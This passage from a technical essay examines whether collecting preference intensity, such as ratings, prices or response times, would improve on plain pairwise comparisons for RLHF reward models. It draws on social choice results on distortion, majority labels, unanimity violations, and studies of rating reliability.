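Between the last two rows, the choices hardly change, but the average time falls by about 40%. So response time is most useful for strong preferences, where the logistic curve flattens and choices barely reflect differences in strength. In the example with the strong minority for A, the votes split evenly, but choices of A would take 4.3 units on average and choices of B would take 6.0. If the strong minority favored B instead, these times would be reversed. One timed choice per person could therefore settle this case, which untimed single choices could not, however many were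 collected.

Real annotation times include much more than the decision. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 50 seconds for an extra 200 words, whichever answer they prefer. An annotator who clicks without reading produces very short times, which count as very strong preferences in the model. Some people are also faster overall, so a developer would need several timed choices from each person to correct for their usual speed.

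Even perfectly measured response times would not answer Whitfill and Slocum's objection that ease and importance are different. A rater may choose quickly when one response has an obvious spelling mistake, but take a while to recognise dangerous medical advice. Judging importance by response time would then give the spelling mistake more weight.

### What each question identifies

| Question | What the answers identify | What the developer must assume |
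|---|---|---|
| Many ratio questions per person | Each person's utilities, roughly, which gives a constant bound on distortion | Utilities add up to 1, with a meaningful zero |
| Marked gaps in a ranking | At most a better bound | Utilities add up to 1, and everyone's marks mean the same |
| How many people pass a distance threshold | A better bound | Preferences behave like distances |
| One plain comparison per person | Average utility | Linear utilities, equal overall intensity and pairs in every direction |
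| Two plain comparisons per person | Average utility and the spread | The same as for one, plus a record of who gave which answers |
| One graded comparison per person | Average utility and the spread | The same as for one, plus pairs of known size and a shared threshold |
| Best of three | Which answers the same people like | A suitable model of how values vary together |
| Response time | Strength of preference | Time depends on strength and little else |

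Most of these questions cannot show that Carla cares more than Ana about everything. Ratio questions only compare a person's utilities with each other, and the linear model assumes there is no such difference between people. A threshold in absolute terms, such as "much better", could reveal the difference in principle, because a person who cared little about anything would rarely say yes. But this works only if Ana and Carla mean the same thing by "much", which a developer who sees only their answers cannot check.

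## Whether typical losses resemble the worst case

The bounds on rankings assume an adversary who sees the ballots and then picks the utilities that make the chosen option look worst. Real annotators' utilities aren't picked this way. If they arise more or less by chance, rankings might lose much less welfare, and asking about intensity would then recover less.

### The best rule for random utilities

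Suppose each person's utilities are drawn independently from one known distribution that treats all options alike. Boutilier and colleagues proved that the rule with the highest expected welfare is then a scoring rule, in which an option in kth place on someone's list gets as many points as people's kth choices are worth on average. This is because a person's expected utility for an option depends only on where they ranked it, and the option's expected welfare is the sum of these expected utilities.

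The points depend on the shape of the distribution. The table gives them for ten options. The last two columns apply them to the 90 voters from the earlier example, who all rank b second and divide their first places among nine favourites. These columns assume the favourites share the lower places evenly.

| Distribution of utilities | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 10th place | Expected welfare of b | Expected welfare of each favourite |
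|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 74 | 42 |
| Exponential with mean 1 (many weak, a few strong) | 2.93 | 1.93 | 1.43 | 0.10 | 174 | 81 |
| 1 with a chance of 1%, otherwise 0 | 0.096 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | almost 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

When utilities are uniform, points fall in equal steps from one place to the next, which is the Borda rule. A reward model that ranks answers by Borda score would then make the best possible use of rankings. When utilities are rare and intense, first place gets 96% of the points, and the best rule is close to plurality. So although the ballots are the same, b is the better choice in the first two rows and any of the favourites is better in the third.

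Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, proved that with only two options, the majority's choice has the highest expected welfare whatever the shape of the distribution of utilities. In the ibuprofen example, if we knew only that two of three people prefer A and that utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, A would have an expected total of 1.67 and B 1.33.

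With three people this is only a rough guide, and B would still be better 21% of the time. But if 3,000 people split two to one in favour of A, A's total would be 333 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 13, so asking about intensity would almost never change the choice. This follows from assuming independence, meaning that the side a person takes is unrelated to how strongly they feel. The example with Carla doesn't fit that assumption, because the only person with a lot at stake is also the only one who prefers B.

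### Two ways to average the loss

Expected distortion, the measure that Gonczarowski and colleagues use, takes the worst case over ballots but averages over the utilities consistent with them. It also inverts the usual ratio, so it is the average share of the best possible welfare that a rule achieves, and higher is better. They have in mind a city that adopts a voting rule for years. A rule that does well on average across elections could still pick a winner in one of them who looks like a poor choice given the ballots, and newspapers would report it.

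Average distortion, which Caragiannis and Fehrs introduced, also averages over the ballots. It divides the expected welfare of the best option by the expected welfare of the chosen one, so cases with high stakes count more. Suppose a rule faces two equally likely cases. In the first it picks the best option, worth 1, and in the second it picks an option worth 50 when the best is worth 100. The rule's share of the best possible welfare averages 0.75 across the two cases, but its average distortion is 50.5/25.5, or about 2, which corresponds to a share of about 0.5.

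The best scoring rule requires the designer to know the distribution. Gonczarowski and colleagues propose binomial voting for designers who don't. With m options, kth place earns

C(m, k) + C(m, k + 1) + … + C(m, m)

points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For four options this gives 15, 11, 5 and 1 points. Dividing by 16 gives the chance that at least one, two, three or four of four coin tosses land heads, which is also the chance that a person's first, second, third or fourth choice is worth at least the median utility. The rule therefore picks the option that the most people can be expected to value at or above the median.

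If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and have median ν, binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 of the expected welfare of the best rule. For a fixed distribution and enough people, nearly the same guarantee holds for expected distortion. The average option is valued at ν or more by at least half of the people, and the winner does at least as well as that average. The winner's expected welfare is therefore at least ν/2 per person, and no option can be worth more than 1 per person.

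For uniform utilities, this guarantee is only a quarter of the best expected welfare. Drawing an option at random would also meet it, because the mean of non-negative utilities is never below half their median. For rare, intense utilities, the median is 0, so the guarantee is 0 too. Binomial voting would pick b in all three rows of the table, and in the third row b is worth only 40% as much as a favourite.

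No rule can avoid this problem entirely. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that for any fixed share of the best expected welfare, however small, there are ballots and two distributions for which no single option achieves that share under both. But if the designer knows the distribution's three quartiles, a version of binomial voting guarantees a quarter of their sum, which is 0.375 for uniform utilities.

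A developer could get this information by asking a small sample of annotators for ratings. Boutilier and colleagues use sampled utilities to choose the scoring rule itself. In their tests on simulated utilities and one real dataset, the resulting rules had very low expected distortion, as did simpler rules such as Borda. With this approach, the developer uses the sample's intensity ratings to decide how to interpret everyone else's rankings, so most annotators never have to give ratings.

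### When almost nobody cares

Caragiannis and Fehrs showed that rankings can still perform very badly when utilities are random. Suppose 1,000 people rank ten options, and each person's utility for each option has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0. On average, only one of the 10,000 utilities is 1. The person with that utility ranks that option first, while everyone else values all ten options at 0 and ranks them at random.

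Only about one of the 1,000 first choices reflects a real preference. The plurality winner gets about 115 of them by luck, so it has roughly an 11.5% chance of being the option that somebody cares about. Its expected welfare is 0.115, compared with 0.68 for the best option, so the average distortion is about 6. With 100 options and 100,000 people it would be about 59. Caragiannis and Fehrs proved that every rule that uses only rankings, including rules that use lotteries, has average distortion of order m on examples like this. Choosing an option at random without looking at the ballots has distortion of at most m, so the ballots are nearly useless here.

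The example works only if the chance that a person cares about an option shrinks as the population grows. If the chance stays at 1 in 10,000 but a million people vote, about 100 people care about each option. The best of the ten then has about 115 people who care about it, and a random draw loses only about 13% of the best available welfare. Rankings fail in the example because all the welfare at stake depends on one or two people, and the other 998 or so outvote them.

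When utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, average distortion is at most 2 even if the option is chosen at random, because every option has an expected value of 0.5 per person and none can be worth more than 1. The actual distortion is usually much lower. With 1,000 people and ten options, the best option has a total utility of about 514 on average and a random one has 500, a ratio of 1.03.

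However, this figure is low because the model makes all the options nearly equal, so even a poor choice loses little. It is not evidence that rankings are informative. Gonczarowski and colleagues name this near-equality as the main limitation of their work, since in reality some options are stronger than others and people who like one option tend to like similar ones. For example, a chatbot answer with a factual error is worse for nearly everyone.

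### One question about a random utility

When every utility is either 0 or 1, a ranking lists the options a person values before those they don't, so the only missing information is where the first group ends. Caragiannis and Fehrs found that asking each person one well-chosen question reveals enough about this cutoff to keep average distortion below a constant.

Suppose there are 20 options and each is worth 1 to a given person with probability 0.25. A typical person values five of them, so the method is to ask everyone whether their fifth choice is worth 1. About 59% say yes, which means all of their top five are worth 1. The winner is the option that appears most often in the top fives of the people who said yes. Asking people whether their first choice is worth 1 would reveal almost nothing, since 99.7% of them value at least one option and would say yes.

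If people value fewer than one option on average, the method instead asks each person about their favourite. In the example with 1,000 people, this finds the one person who cares.

The average distortion is at most 27, whatever the probability and however many people and options there are. In the worst case, deterministic rules that ask each person one question still have distortion of at least order √m, where m is the number of options, even with yes-or-no utilities. Choosing an option at random never has distortion above m, so the bound of 27 improves on a random choice only when there are more than 27 options. But when people value less than one option on average, which is where rankings alone performed so badly, the proof gives a bound of 2.6.

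For other distributions, Caragiannis and Fehrs pick a threshold at random from a list in which each value is about double the previous one. They treat any answer at or above the threshold as a yes and then apply the same method. With mean μ and variance σ², the average distortion is at most of order

log m + log(σ² / μ²)

The second term grows when a few utilities are much larger than the rest, because the list then needs more thresholds to cover the range. The constants are also large, so the proven bound for exponential utilities and ten options is over 1,000. A random draw has an average distortion of at most 2.93, because no option can be worth more than everyone's first choices combined. The limit for a random draw stays below the proven bound however long the list is, so the theorem gives no useful figure here. The method may still do much better in practice than its bound.

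### Losses measured on real ratings

Researchers can also measure the loss directly by treating people's ratings as utilities, deriving rankings or comparisons from them, and calculating how much of the total rating a method loses when it uses only the order.

Several tests suggest that losses on real ballots are smaller than in the theory's examples. *Low-Distortion Social Welfare Functions* (2019), which studies rules that output a whole ranking, found that Borda typically came close to the best possible welfare on problems with more than ten options. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* derived rankings from MovieLens film ratings and a survey of opinions about abortion, but still assumed worst-case utilities. On these rankings, the worst-case loss fell as the number of features that people care about grew, although the theoretical lower bounds rise with that number.

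Brodkey and colleagues made the most detailed measurement, using the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,744 people rated the same four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and set aside 375 people to help choose groups to study. They trained on nine tenths of the other 3,369 people and measured welfare on the remaining tenth, repeating this over 100 splits. For each person in the training data, they simulated one comparison, in which the higher-rated coffee won and a coin toss settled ties. They limited each lottery's KL divergence from equal chances, so no coffee's probability could rise from 25% to more than about 73%.

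| Method | Distortion for everyone | Distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | 1.005 | 1.28 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.012 | 1.25 |
| GLHF with group information | 0.992 | 1.08 |

The second column is the more relevant one for intensity questions. NLHF saw no ratings and its comparisons contained no noise, so the theory offers no finite guarantee for it. Yet it came within about 0.5% of the best single lottery for the whole population, which means that accurate intensity reports could have added almost nothing. (GLHF can score below 1 because it gives different coffees to different people.)

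The large losses in the third column come from disagreement between groups. People aged 45 or over, women and people with little coffee expertise tended to disagree with the overall population. NLHF favoured the coffees most people liked, which left some groups worse off than if every coffee had been given an equal chance. Equal chances had a worst-group distortion of only 1.12. Asking everyone how strongly they felt would not fix this, because any single lottery will disappoint someone, but knowing which group each person belonged to did help.

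The five-point scale also limits what the study could find, because it cannot show that one person cares 100 times as much as another. It also treats each step as equally valuable to everyone. Brodkey and colleagues add that the ratios depend on giving the lowest rating a utility of zero, and that they chose the groups partly because those groups disagreed with the majority.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of distortion on people's own ratings of chatbot answers, although datasets such as PRISM contain ratings that could be used for one. Brodkey and colleagues ran a synthetic version in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each of sixteen personas. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 with group information and 1.36 for NLHF. The pattern matches the coffee study, but the ratings come from one model's simulation of how people differ.

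Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, used data closer to real users. They studied 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, and three datasets of moral choices. They estimated each person's utilities from that person's choices, then measured how much welfare a system loses by answering each question as a randomly chosen person would instead of always picking the answer with the higher total utility. Welfare here means the improvement over a coin toss.

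| Dataset | Typical margin of the majority | Share of welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 0.41 | 41.8% |
| Food donation | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more. A margin of 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80% to 20%.

These figures overstate what intensity questions could recover. If everyone cared equally and every question split 80 to 20, copying a random person would lose 40% of the available improvement, while a majority vote would lose nothing. Wojtowicz and colleagues make the more informative observation that these datasets do not generally show the dangerous pattern, in which a small group with a very strong preference opposes a nearly indifferent majority.

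This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary chatbot questions, but the method could miss the pattern. It infers intensity from how consistently people choose, and consistency also depends on how easy a difference is to see. The estimates for Community Alignment also rest on about 57 comparisons per person and 15 features of the answers, and they predict only about 75% of the choices not used to fit them.

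### When a minority cares enough

For two answers, a short formula shows what has to be true of a population before intensity changes the decision. Let sᵢ be 1 if person i prefers A and −1 if they prefer B, and let tᵢ be the size of their utility difference. A's average advantage over B is

average of sᵢtᵢ = (average of sᵢ) × (average of tᵢ) + covariance of sᵢ and tᵢ

A majority vote uses only the average of sᵢ. It picks the wrong answer when the losing side cares so much more than the winning side that the covariance outweighs the first term. For Ana, Ben and Carla, the first term is 0.16 and the covariance is −0.36, so B is better by 0.2 per person.

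The more evenly people are split, the less strongly the minority needs to care for its answer to be the better one. A minority of 45% needs to care only about 1.2 times as much as the majority, on average. A minority of 20% needs to care four times as much, and one of 5% needs to care 19 times as much.

Ratios that high require skewed intensities. If utilities are uniformly distributed, the 20% of people with the strongest preferences account for 42% of the total intensity, so they could not outweigh the other 80% even if they all preferred the same answer. If utilities are exponentially distributed, they account for 52%, which is just enough if they all prefer the minority's answer.

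Skewed intensities alone don't cause large losses in a large population, because strong feelings on both sides cancel out. People who prefer one answer must also tend to feel more strongly than people who prefer the other. This can happen by chance when very few people care, as in the example from Caragiannis and Fehrs. In a large population it needs a cause, such as a circumstance that both changes which answer is better for someone and raises the stakes for them. Carla's weak kidneys are one such circumstance, and needing financial aid is another for the applicants who should hear about the Pell Grant.

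It is hard to think of a similar circumstance for coffee. Most chatbot questions may be like coffee, so the average loss over a whole dataset could be almost zero even if rankings fail badly on a few medical or financial questions.

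## Whether annotators' feedback fits the theorems' assumptions

In the coffee study, thousands of people had all tried the same four options, which is rare in annotation projects. The query theorems go further and assume that everyone ranks the same list, answers further questions about it and is then affected by the one option that wins. An annotator, by contrast, usually reads two answers to a prompt, picks one and moves on to a different prompt.

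Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the two settings and conclude that distortion does not carry over directly. In an election, they argue, a worst case over hidden utilities makes sense because the options and voters are finite, people report without noise, and ballots tend to cover every option. RLHF lacks all of these features. But the differences do not all count against intensity questions:

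| The theorems assume | Annotation projects usually have | Effect on the case for intensity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges the same options | One annotator per comparison | Helps simple ratings |
| Complete rankings, free of charge | A choice between two answers, or a ranking of a few | Hurts methods that start from each person's favourite |
| Follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers | Batches of fixed questions | Hurts the committee method, but not fixed questions |
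| A fixed, short list of options | Endless possible answers | Helps, if a few features explain what people value |
| One winner | A policy for many prompts | Helps if some prompts matter much more than others |

### One annotator per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that each comparison usually has only one annotator, because a second would double the cost. Suppose Ana judges the ibuprofen question, Ben a similar question about aspirin and Carla one about cough medicine. Each of them chooses between a short reassurance and a longer warning, with the same utilities as before. Each prompt now has only one judgment, so the aggregation happens inside the reward model. The model treats the three prompts as similar, has no information about who answered which, and learns that reassurances beat warnings two times out of three.

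According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model has to generalise from the answers people judged to new answers, from the dataset's prompts to other prompts, and from the annotators to a wider population. Distortion theorems that assume a fixed electorate and a fixed list of answers don't cover any of these.

Simple ratings still work well after this change. If all three annotators also report how much better their preferred answer is, a model that predicts these differences by least squares learns their average, (0.2 + 0.2 − 1) / 3 = −0.2, so it scores the warning higher. It would learn the same average if all three had judged the same prompt.

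Different people can even receive different questions. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff's *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* describes work by Bhaskar and co-authors in which each person gets a random threshold and approves the options they value above it. If each threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, someone who values an answer at 0.6 says yes 60% of the time, so the share of people who say yes estimates the answer's average utility. In a large population of people like Ana, Ben and Carla, 40% would say yes to answer A and 60% to answer B. With 400 people asked about each answer, that gap is almost six standard errors, and nobody has to rank the answers or respond twice.

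Mandal, Shah and Woodruff assume that everyone gets the same question, because real elections work that way. An annotation project can give different people different questions, but it needs people who can tell whether an answer is worth more than, say, 0.37 on a scale that everyone shares.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Some projects collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on these majority labels follows Copeland's rule if it can give each answer any score. Copeland's rule ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. In an earlier example, 60% of choices favoured A over B, 60% favoured A over C and 95% favoured B over C. A reward model trained on all the individual choices ranks B first, but one trained on majority labels ranks A first, because A beats both rivals and the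 size of B's win over C no longer counts.

Majority labels also exaggerate differences when the reward model pools similar prompts. Suppose two thirds of people prefer reassurances, and three randomly chosen annotators judge each prompt. The majority label favours the reassurance 74% of the time, so the gap between the two answers' scores grows from 0.69 to 1.05. With λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the odds of a reassurance rise from about 1,000 to 1 to about 36,000 to 1. This makes a dataset of comparisons look worse than it needs to, and a developer can fix it at no extra cost by keeping the individual labels.

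Xiao and colleagues see majorities more favourably. When one person labels each pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland rules coincide and an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score. They think this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. But the "majority" for each pair is then just one person. If two thirds of the population prefer A to B, a randomly chosen annotator will still choose B a third of the time, and B then counts as the majority choice in the theorem.

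### Rankings that nobody has

The InstructGPT contractors, who ranked up to nine answers, came fairly close to giving the complete rankings the theorems assume, but most annotators give far less. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha study the case where each person answers only t comparisons about m options and preferences behave like distances, in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*.

Suppose there are 100 answers and each person makes four comparisons of two answers each. Each answer then comes up eight times per 100 people on average, so at least one answer is shown to no more than 8% of people. If the method picks that answer, the 92% who gave no feedback on it may all be at distance 2 from it and distance 0 from the rest, while the other 8% are at distance 1 from everything. The total distance is then 192 per 100 people, which is 24 times the total of 8 for any other answer.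 If the method picks a different answer, the 92% may instead be at distance 0 from the rarely shown answer and distance 2 from the rest. With complete rankings, the worst ratio would be 3.

Incomplete rankings weaken some intensity methods as well as ordinal methods. The top-λ rule requires people to put a value on their favourite options, and finding one person's favourite among m answers takes m − 1 comparisons. An annotator would therefore need three comparisons for four answers, or 999 for 1,000, before the first intensity question. Random thresholds and simple ratings avoid this problem because they work with any answer the annotator has read.

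### Questions that wait for other people's answers

In the committee method, everyone's first answers determine the second question. Ebadian and colleagues note that on a platform where people come and go, it may be impossible to return to someone after learning from others. They therefore look for methods that deal with each person only once.

One of their methods runs in knockout rounds. For 100 answers and four comparisons per person, it divides people into 25 groups. The first group considers five answers. Half of its members each give a point to their favourite. The others then take turns removing a point from their least favourite among the answers that still have points, until one answer is left. The next group compares that answer with four new ones. The method achieves a distortion of order m/t, the best possible rate even for methods that can return to the same people.

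Dealing with each person only once therefore makes the best rate only slightly worse, but fixing everyone's questions in advance makes it much worse. If a person's questions can depend on their own earlier answers but not on anyone else's, the best rate is at least m²/t², or 625 in this example instead of 25. If the questions can't depend on any answers, it is m²/t, or 2,500.

A project with thousands of prompts and a few annotators per prompt cannot run 25 groups on each prompt, or even the committee method's two rounds. This matters less for short lists, because the top-λ rule needs only one round.

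### Endless answers, but perhaps few features

The bounds in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* depend on d, the number of features that people care about, rather than on the number of possible answers. The paper assumes that each person's weights on these features are non-negative and add up to 1, and that the same is true of each answer's feature values.

For rules that name a single winner, the paper gives a method with a distortion of at most d³, where d is the number of features. For each feature, the method shortlists the answer with the most of that feature, and then everyone votes for their favourite on the shortlist. With four features, everyone gives at least one feature a weight of 0.25 or more. If the answers are varied enough to reflect everyone's weights, the answer shortlisted for that feature has a value of at least 0.25 on it. Each person's favourite on the shortlist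 is therefore worth at least 1/16 to them. The winner gets at least a quarter of the votes, so its average utility is at least 1/64.

Lotteries have lower distortion, of order √d when the method has access to the answers' features and of order d when it does not. None of these bounds gets worse when a language model adds a paraphrase of an existing answer. But under unit-sum utilities, the paraphrase takes a share of each person's fixed total utility, which changes what the same rankings imply about the other answers.

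Features reduce the need for rankings, but they reduce the number of intensity questions needed even more. If utility is a weighted sum of four known features, accurate ratings of four suitably different answers determine a person's utility for every possible answer. If a developer needs only the average weights, each annotator can rate a single answer. With four features, the d³ bound is 64, even with complete rankings of the shortlist.

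### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) contains the proof mentioned earlier that a reward model can violate unanimity. Under unanimity, one of the weakest requirements in social choice theory, an answer that everyone prefers to another should score higher.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, friendliness and accuracy. Everyone values accuracy. Two thirds of people also like friendliness, while the other third dislike it just as much. Nobody makes mistakes, and the dataset contains equal numbers of two kinds of comparison:

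| The first answer is | Average utility gain | Share of people who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| One step friendlier | 0.33 | 67% |
| Two steps friendlier and one step more accurate | 1.67 | 67% |

(Each step changes a person's utility by 1. People who dislike friendliness still reject the first answer in the second row, because they lose 2 and gain only 1.)

To match the first row, the reward model needs a weight of log 2, or 0.69, on friendliness. Two steps of friendliness are then worth 1.39, but the total gap in the second row must also be 0.69, so the weight on accuracy must be −0.69. The reward model therefore scores the more accurate of two equally friendly answers lower, even though everyone prefers that answer.

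Enough comparisons between answers that differ only in accuracy would correct this. In this example, the weight on accuracy stays negative until they make up about 3% of the data. Ge and colleagues prove that the problem can occur even when everyone ranks every answer, so that each pair is equally common. Their proof uses three answers and a near copy of each. Everyone agrees about one of the near-identical pairs, but the two answers differ so little that misranking them adds almost nothing to the loss. The result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and many other convex losses. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended it to richer reward functions than weighted sums.

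Majority labels guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected when each answer can receive any score. But Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, every rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate a unanimous preference. Their alternative builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers the answers that some set of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority.

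Accurate intensity reports would solve this problem more simply. A least-squares fit to the average gains in the table gives the population's true average weights, 0.33 for friendliness and 1 for accuracy. The comparisons failed because 67% of people chose the first answer in both rows, although the gain was five times as large in the second row. Noise would also help. If people chose according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, 58% would choose the first answer in the first row and 72% in the second, and accuracy would get a positive weight of about 0.35.

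It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Large reward models learn their own features, and Halpern and colleagues describe fixed features as an analytically convenient special case. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods.

### One winner or many prompts

An election has one outcome, but a chatbot answers millions of prompts, so a bad choice on one of them may hardly matter. Suppose a developer has 100 prompts, each with a best answer worth 1.8 in total. The model gives the best answer to 99 of them and makes the majority's mistake on the ibuprofen question, where its answer is worth 1.2. Over all 100 prompts, the ratio of the best possible welfare to the model's is 1.003.

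Now suppose the ibuprofen question matters 100 times as much as any of the others, so that its two answers are worth 120 and 180. The ratio rises to 1.20, although the annotators' choices stay the same, as in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. This makes the second case a better argument for intensity questions than most of the theorems about single elections. But rating each answer from 1 to 5 would not distinguish the two cases if annotators used the whole scale on every prompt.

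### Counting what each question costs

Query theorems assume that everyone's ranking is already known and count only the queries about intensity. *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, by Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, instead counts all the bits in each person's response. Naming a favourite among m options takes log₂ m bits, and a complete ranking takes log₂(m!). The paper assumes that each person's utilities sum to 1 and that nothing is known beforehand about anyone's preferences.

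One extra bit of feedback per person can lower distortion considerably. If people choose among m = 100 options and name only their favourite, the distortion is of order m², or 10,000. If each person also says whether that favourite is worth more than 1/√m, or 0.1, the distortion falls to order m√m, or 1,000.

Sorting options into coarse value bands can even take fewer bits than ranking them. For 1,000 options, placing each in one of 11 bands takes about 3,500 bits, while a ranking takes about 8,500. The bands also keep the distortion below a constant, which rankings cannot do, because the bands show roughly how much each option is worth. Most of a ranking's bits record the order of options with similar values. With ten options the difference in bits is small, since four bands take 20 bits and a ranking about 22.

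The rate mentioned earlier, about m/D bits per person for a distortion of D, comes from Mandal, Shah and Woodruff and applies when the question is fixed in advance. They also proved that about m/D³ bits per person are enough if one question is picked at random and everyone answers it. With 1,000 options and a distortion of 10, each person then needs to give about one bit instead of about 100.

Comparisons also need few bits when preferences behave like distances. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that a deterministic method with a distortion of α needs at least 2n/(α + 1) bits in total from n people, however many rounds it uses. For a distortion of 3, that is an average of half a bit per person. The minimum exists because people who have said nothing might all prefer the option that lost.

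However, bits are a poor measure of an annotator's time, because annotators spend most of it reading. At 240 words a minute, two 200-word answers take 100 seconds to read, and the choice between them provides one bit. Nine such answers take seven and a half minutes to read, and a ranking of them provides about 18 bits. Once someone has read both answers in a pair, asking how much better one is adds little time, as Whitfill and Slocum's figure of 6 to 10% suggests. Even a price accurate enough only to place the improvement in one of four bands adds up to two bits. A new person asked to value an answer has to read it in full first.

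A fair comparison would therefore fix the number of paid hours, including training and quality checks. If a plain choice takes three minutes, 100 hours would buy any of these datasets:

- 2,000 pairs, each with one plain choice
- 1,000 pairs, each with plain choices from two people
- about 1,820 to 1,880 pairs, each with a choice and a price

All three should use the same prompts and the same population of annotators, and the trained models should have the same KL limit. Each dataset should also get a training method that suits it. If a developer has reduced the plain choices to majority labels, comparing prices with them would unfairly favor the prices.

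The choice of test matters just as much. Developers often judge a model by how often people prefer its answers to another model's. Under that test, Ana's and Ben's mild preferences count as two wins against Carla's one, so a model could score lower for raising total welfare. But a test based on intensity ratings would favour a model trained on such ratings if the test and training ratings contained the same errors. A better test would independently measure outcomes that matter to users, such as whether people with weak kidneys avoided a dangerous combination of drugs.

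### Whether summed utility is the right target

These comparisons all assume that the developer wants the highest total utility. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff defend this goal by saying it has firm foundations in economic theory. A common argument is that someone who did not know whether they would be Ana, Ben or Carla would want B, the answer with the higher average utility.

Dai and Fleisig give one reason for doubt, which is that people may not know their own utilities. If so, Carla has no number to report, and an intensity question may prompt her to make one up. Dai and Fleisig suggest keeping the insight behind distortion without asking for a utility for every answer, for example by weighting each feature of a text by its importance. Someone may prefer both longer answers and answers without gendered stereotypes, but care much more that the model learns to avoid the stereotypes.

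They also doubt that one rule suits every decision. Choosing the best explanation of a maths problem differs from choosing how a chatbot should discuss a conspiracy theory. They cite the political theorist David Miller's view that the Borda rule often works well but that key normative decisions might demand majority rule. On such questions, summing utilities would give more power to whoever felt most strongly. Ge and colleagues similarly argue that when people disagree because their values differ, it may be better to judge a method by principles such as unanimity and respect for majorities.

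A developer who accepts majority rule for a question doesn't need intensity ratings for it. Xiao and colleagues propose another target that needs only choice frequencies, in which a model gives each answer as often as people prefer it, so an answer preferred by 60% of people appears 60% of the time. In the ibuprofen example, the model would give A two thirds of the time, for an expected total of 1.4. This is better than always giving the majority's choice, at 1.2, but worse than always giving B, at 1.8.

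Other targets need more information about intensity than the sum does. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first. For the ibuprofen answers, Carla's zero makes A's product 0 whatever Ana and Ben report, while B's product is 0.16. To maximise the product, a developer has to know more than each answer's average utility, including how many people, like Carla, get zero utility from an answer.

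## How reliable human intensity judgements are

Dai and Fleisig doubt that people always know their own utilities. Even people who know roughly how strongly they feel may be bad at putting a number on it.

People often judge answers better when they compare them than when they rate them. If they judged equally well in both formats, ratings would never be worse than comparisons, because scoring two answers also puts them in order, and a developer who wants only the order could ignore the rest.

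### Comparing and scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned each task's 100 participants to one of two versions. In one, participants gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. In the other, participants saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and calculated how often participants in each version got the order wrong.

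| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
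| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task. For distances between cities, the scores put pairs in the right order only slightly more often than chance. However, the gap in error was only 5 and 2 percentage points in the last two tasks, which are the most like judging chatbot answers. Those two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" means how often people disagreed with each other. Comparing was probably faster partly because people gave one answer per pair instead of two.

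*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a similar pattern among five experts judging paintings. They agreed more on pairwise choices than on scores in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for the use of colour. This suggests that comparing helps most when the criteria are vague, and "helpfulness" is at least as vague as any criterion the experts used.

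These two studies are strong evidence that developers who need only an order should ask for one. They are weaker evidence against intensity questions, because they measure how well people order items or how much they agree about them. Neither tests whether someone who says an answer is five times better is closer to the truth than someone who says it is twice as good.

### When a noisy number is worth more than a choice

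Even if scores are noisier, each one can contain more information. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off for d items and n judgements. A score equals the item's true quality plus random error with standard deviation σc. A comparison depends on the difference between two qualities plus random error with standard deviation σo. (This is the Thurstone model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses a normal curve.) If people score every item equally often, the best achievable squared error per item is

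d × σc² / n

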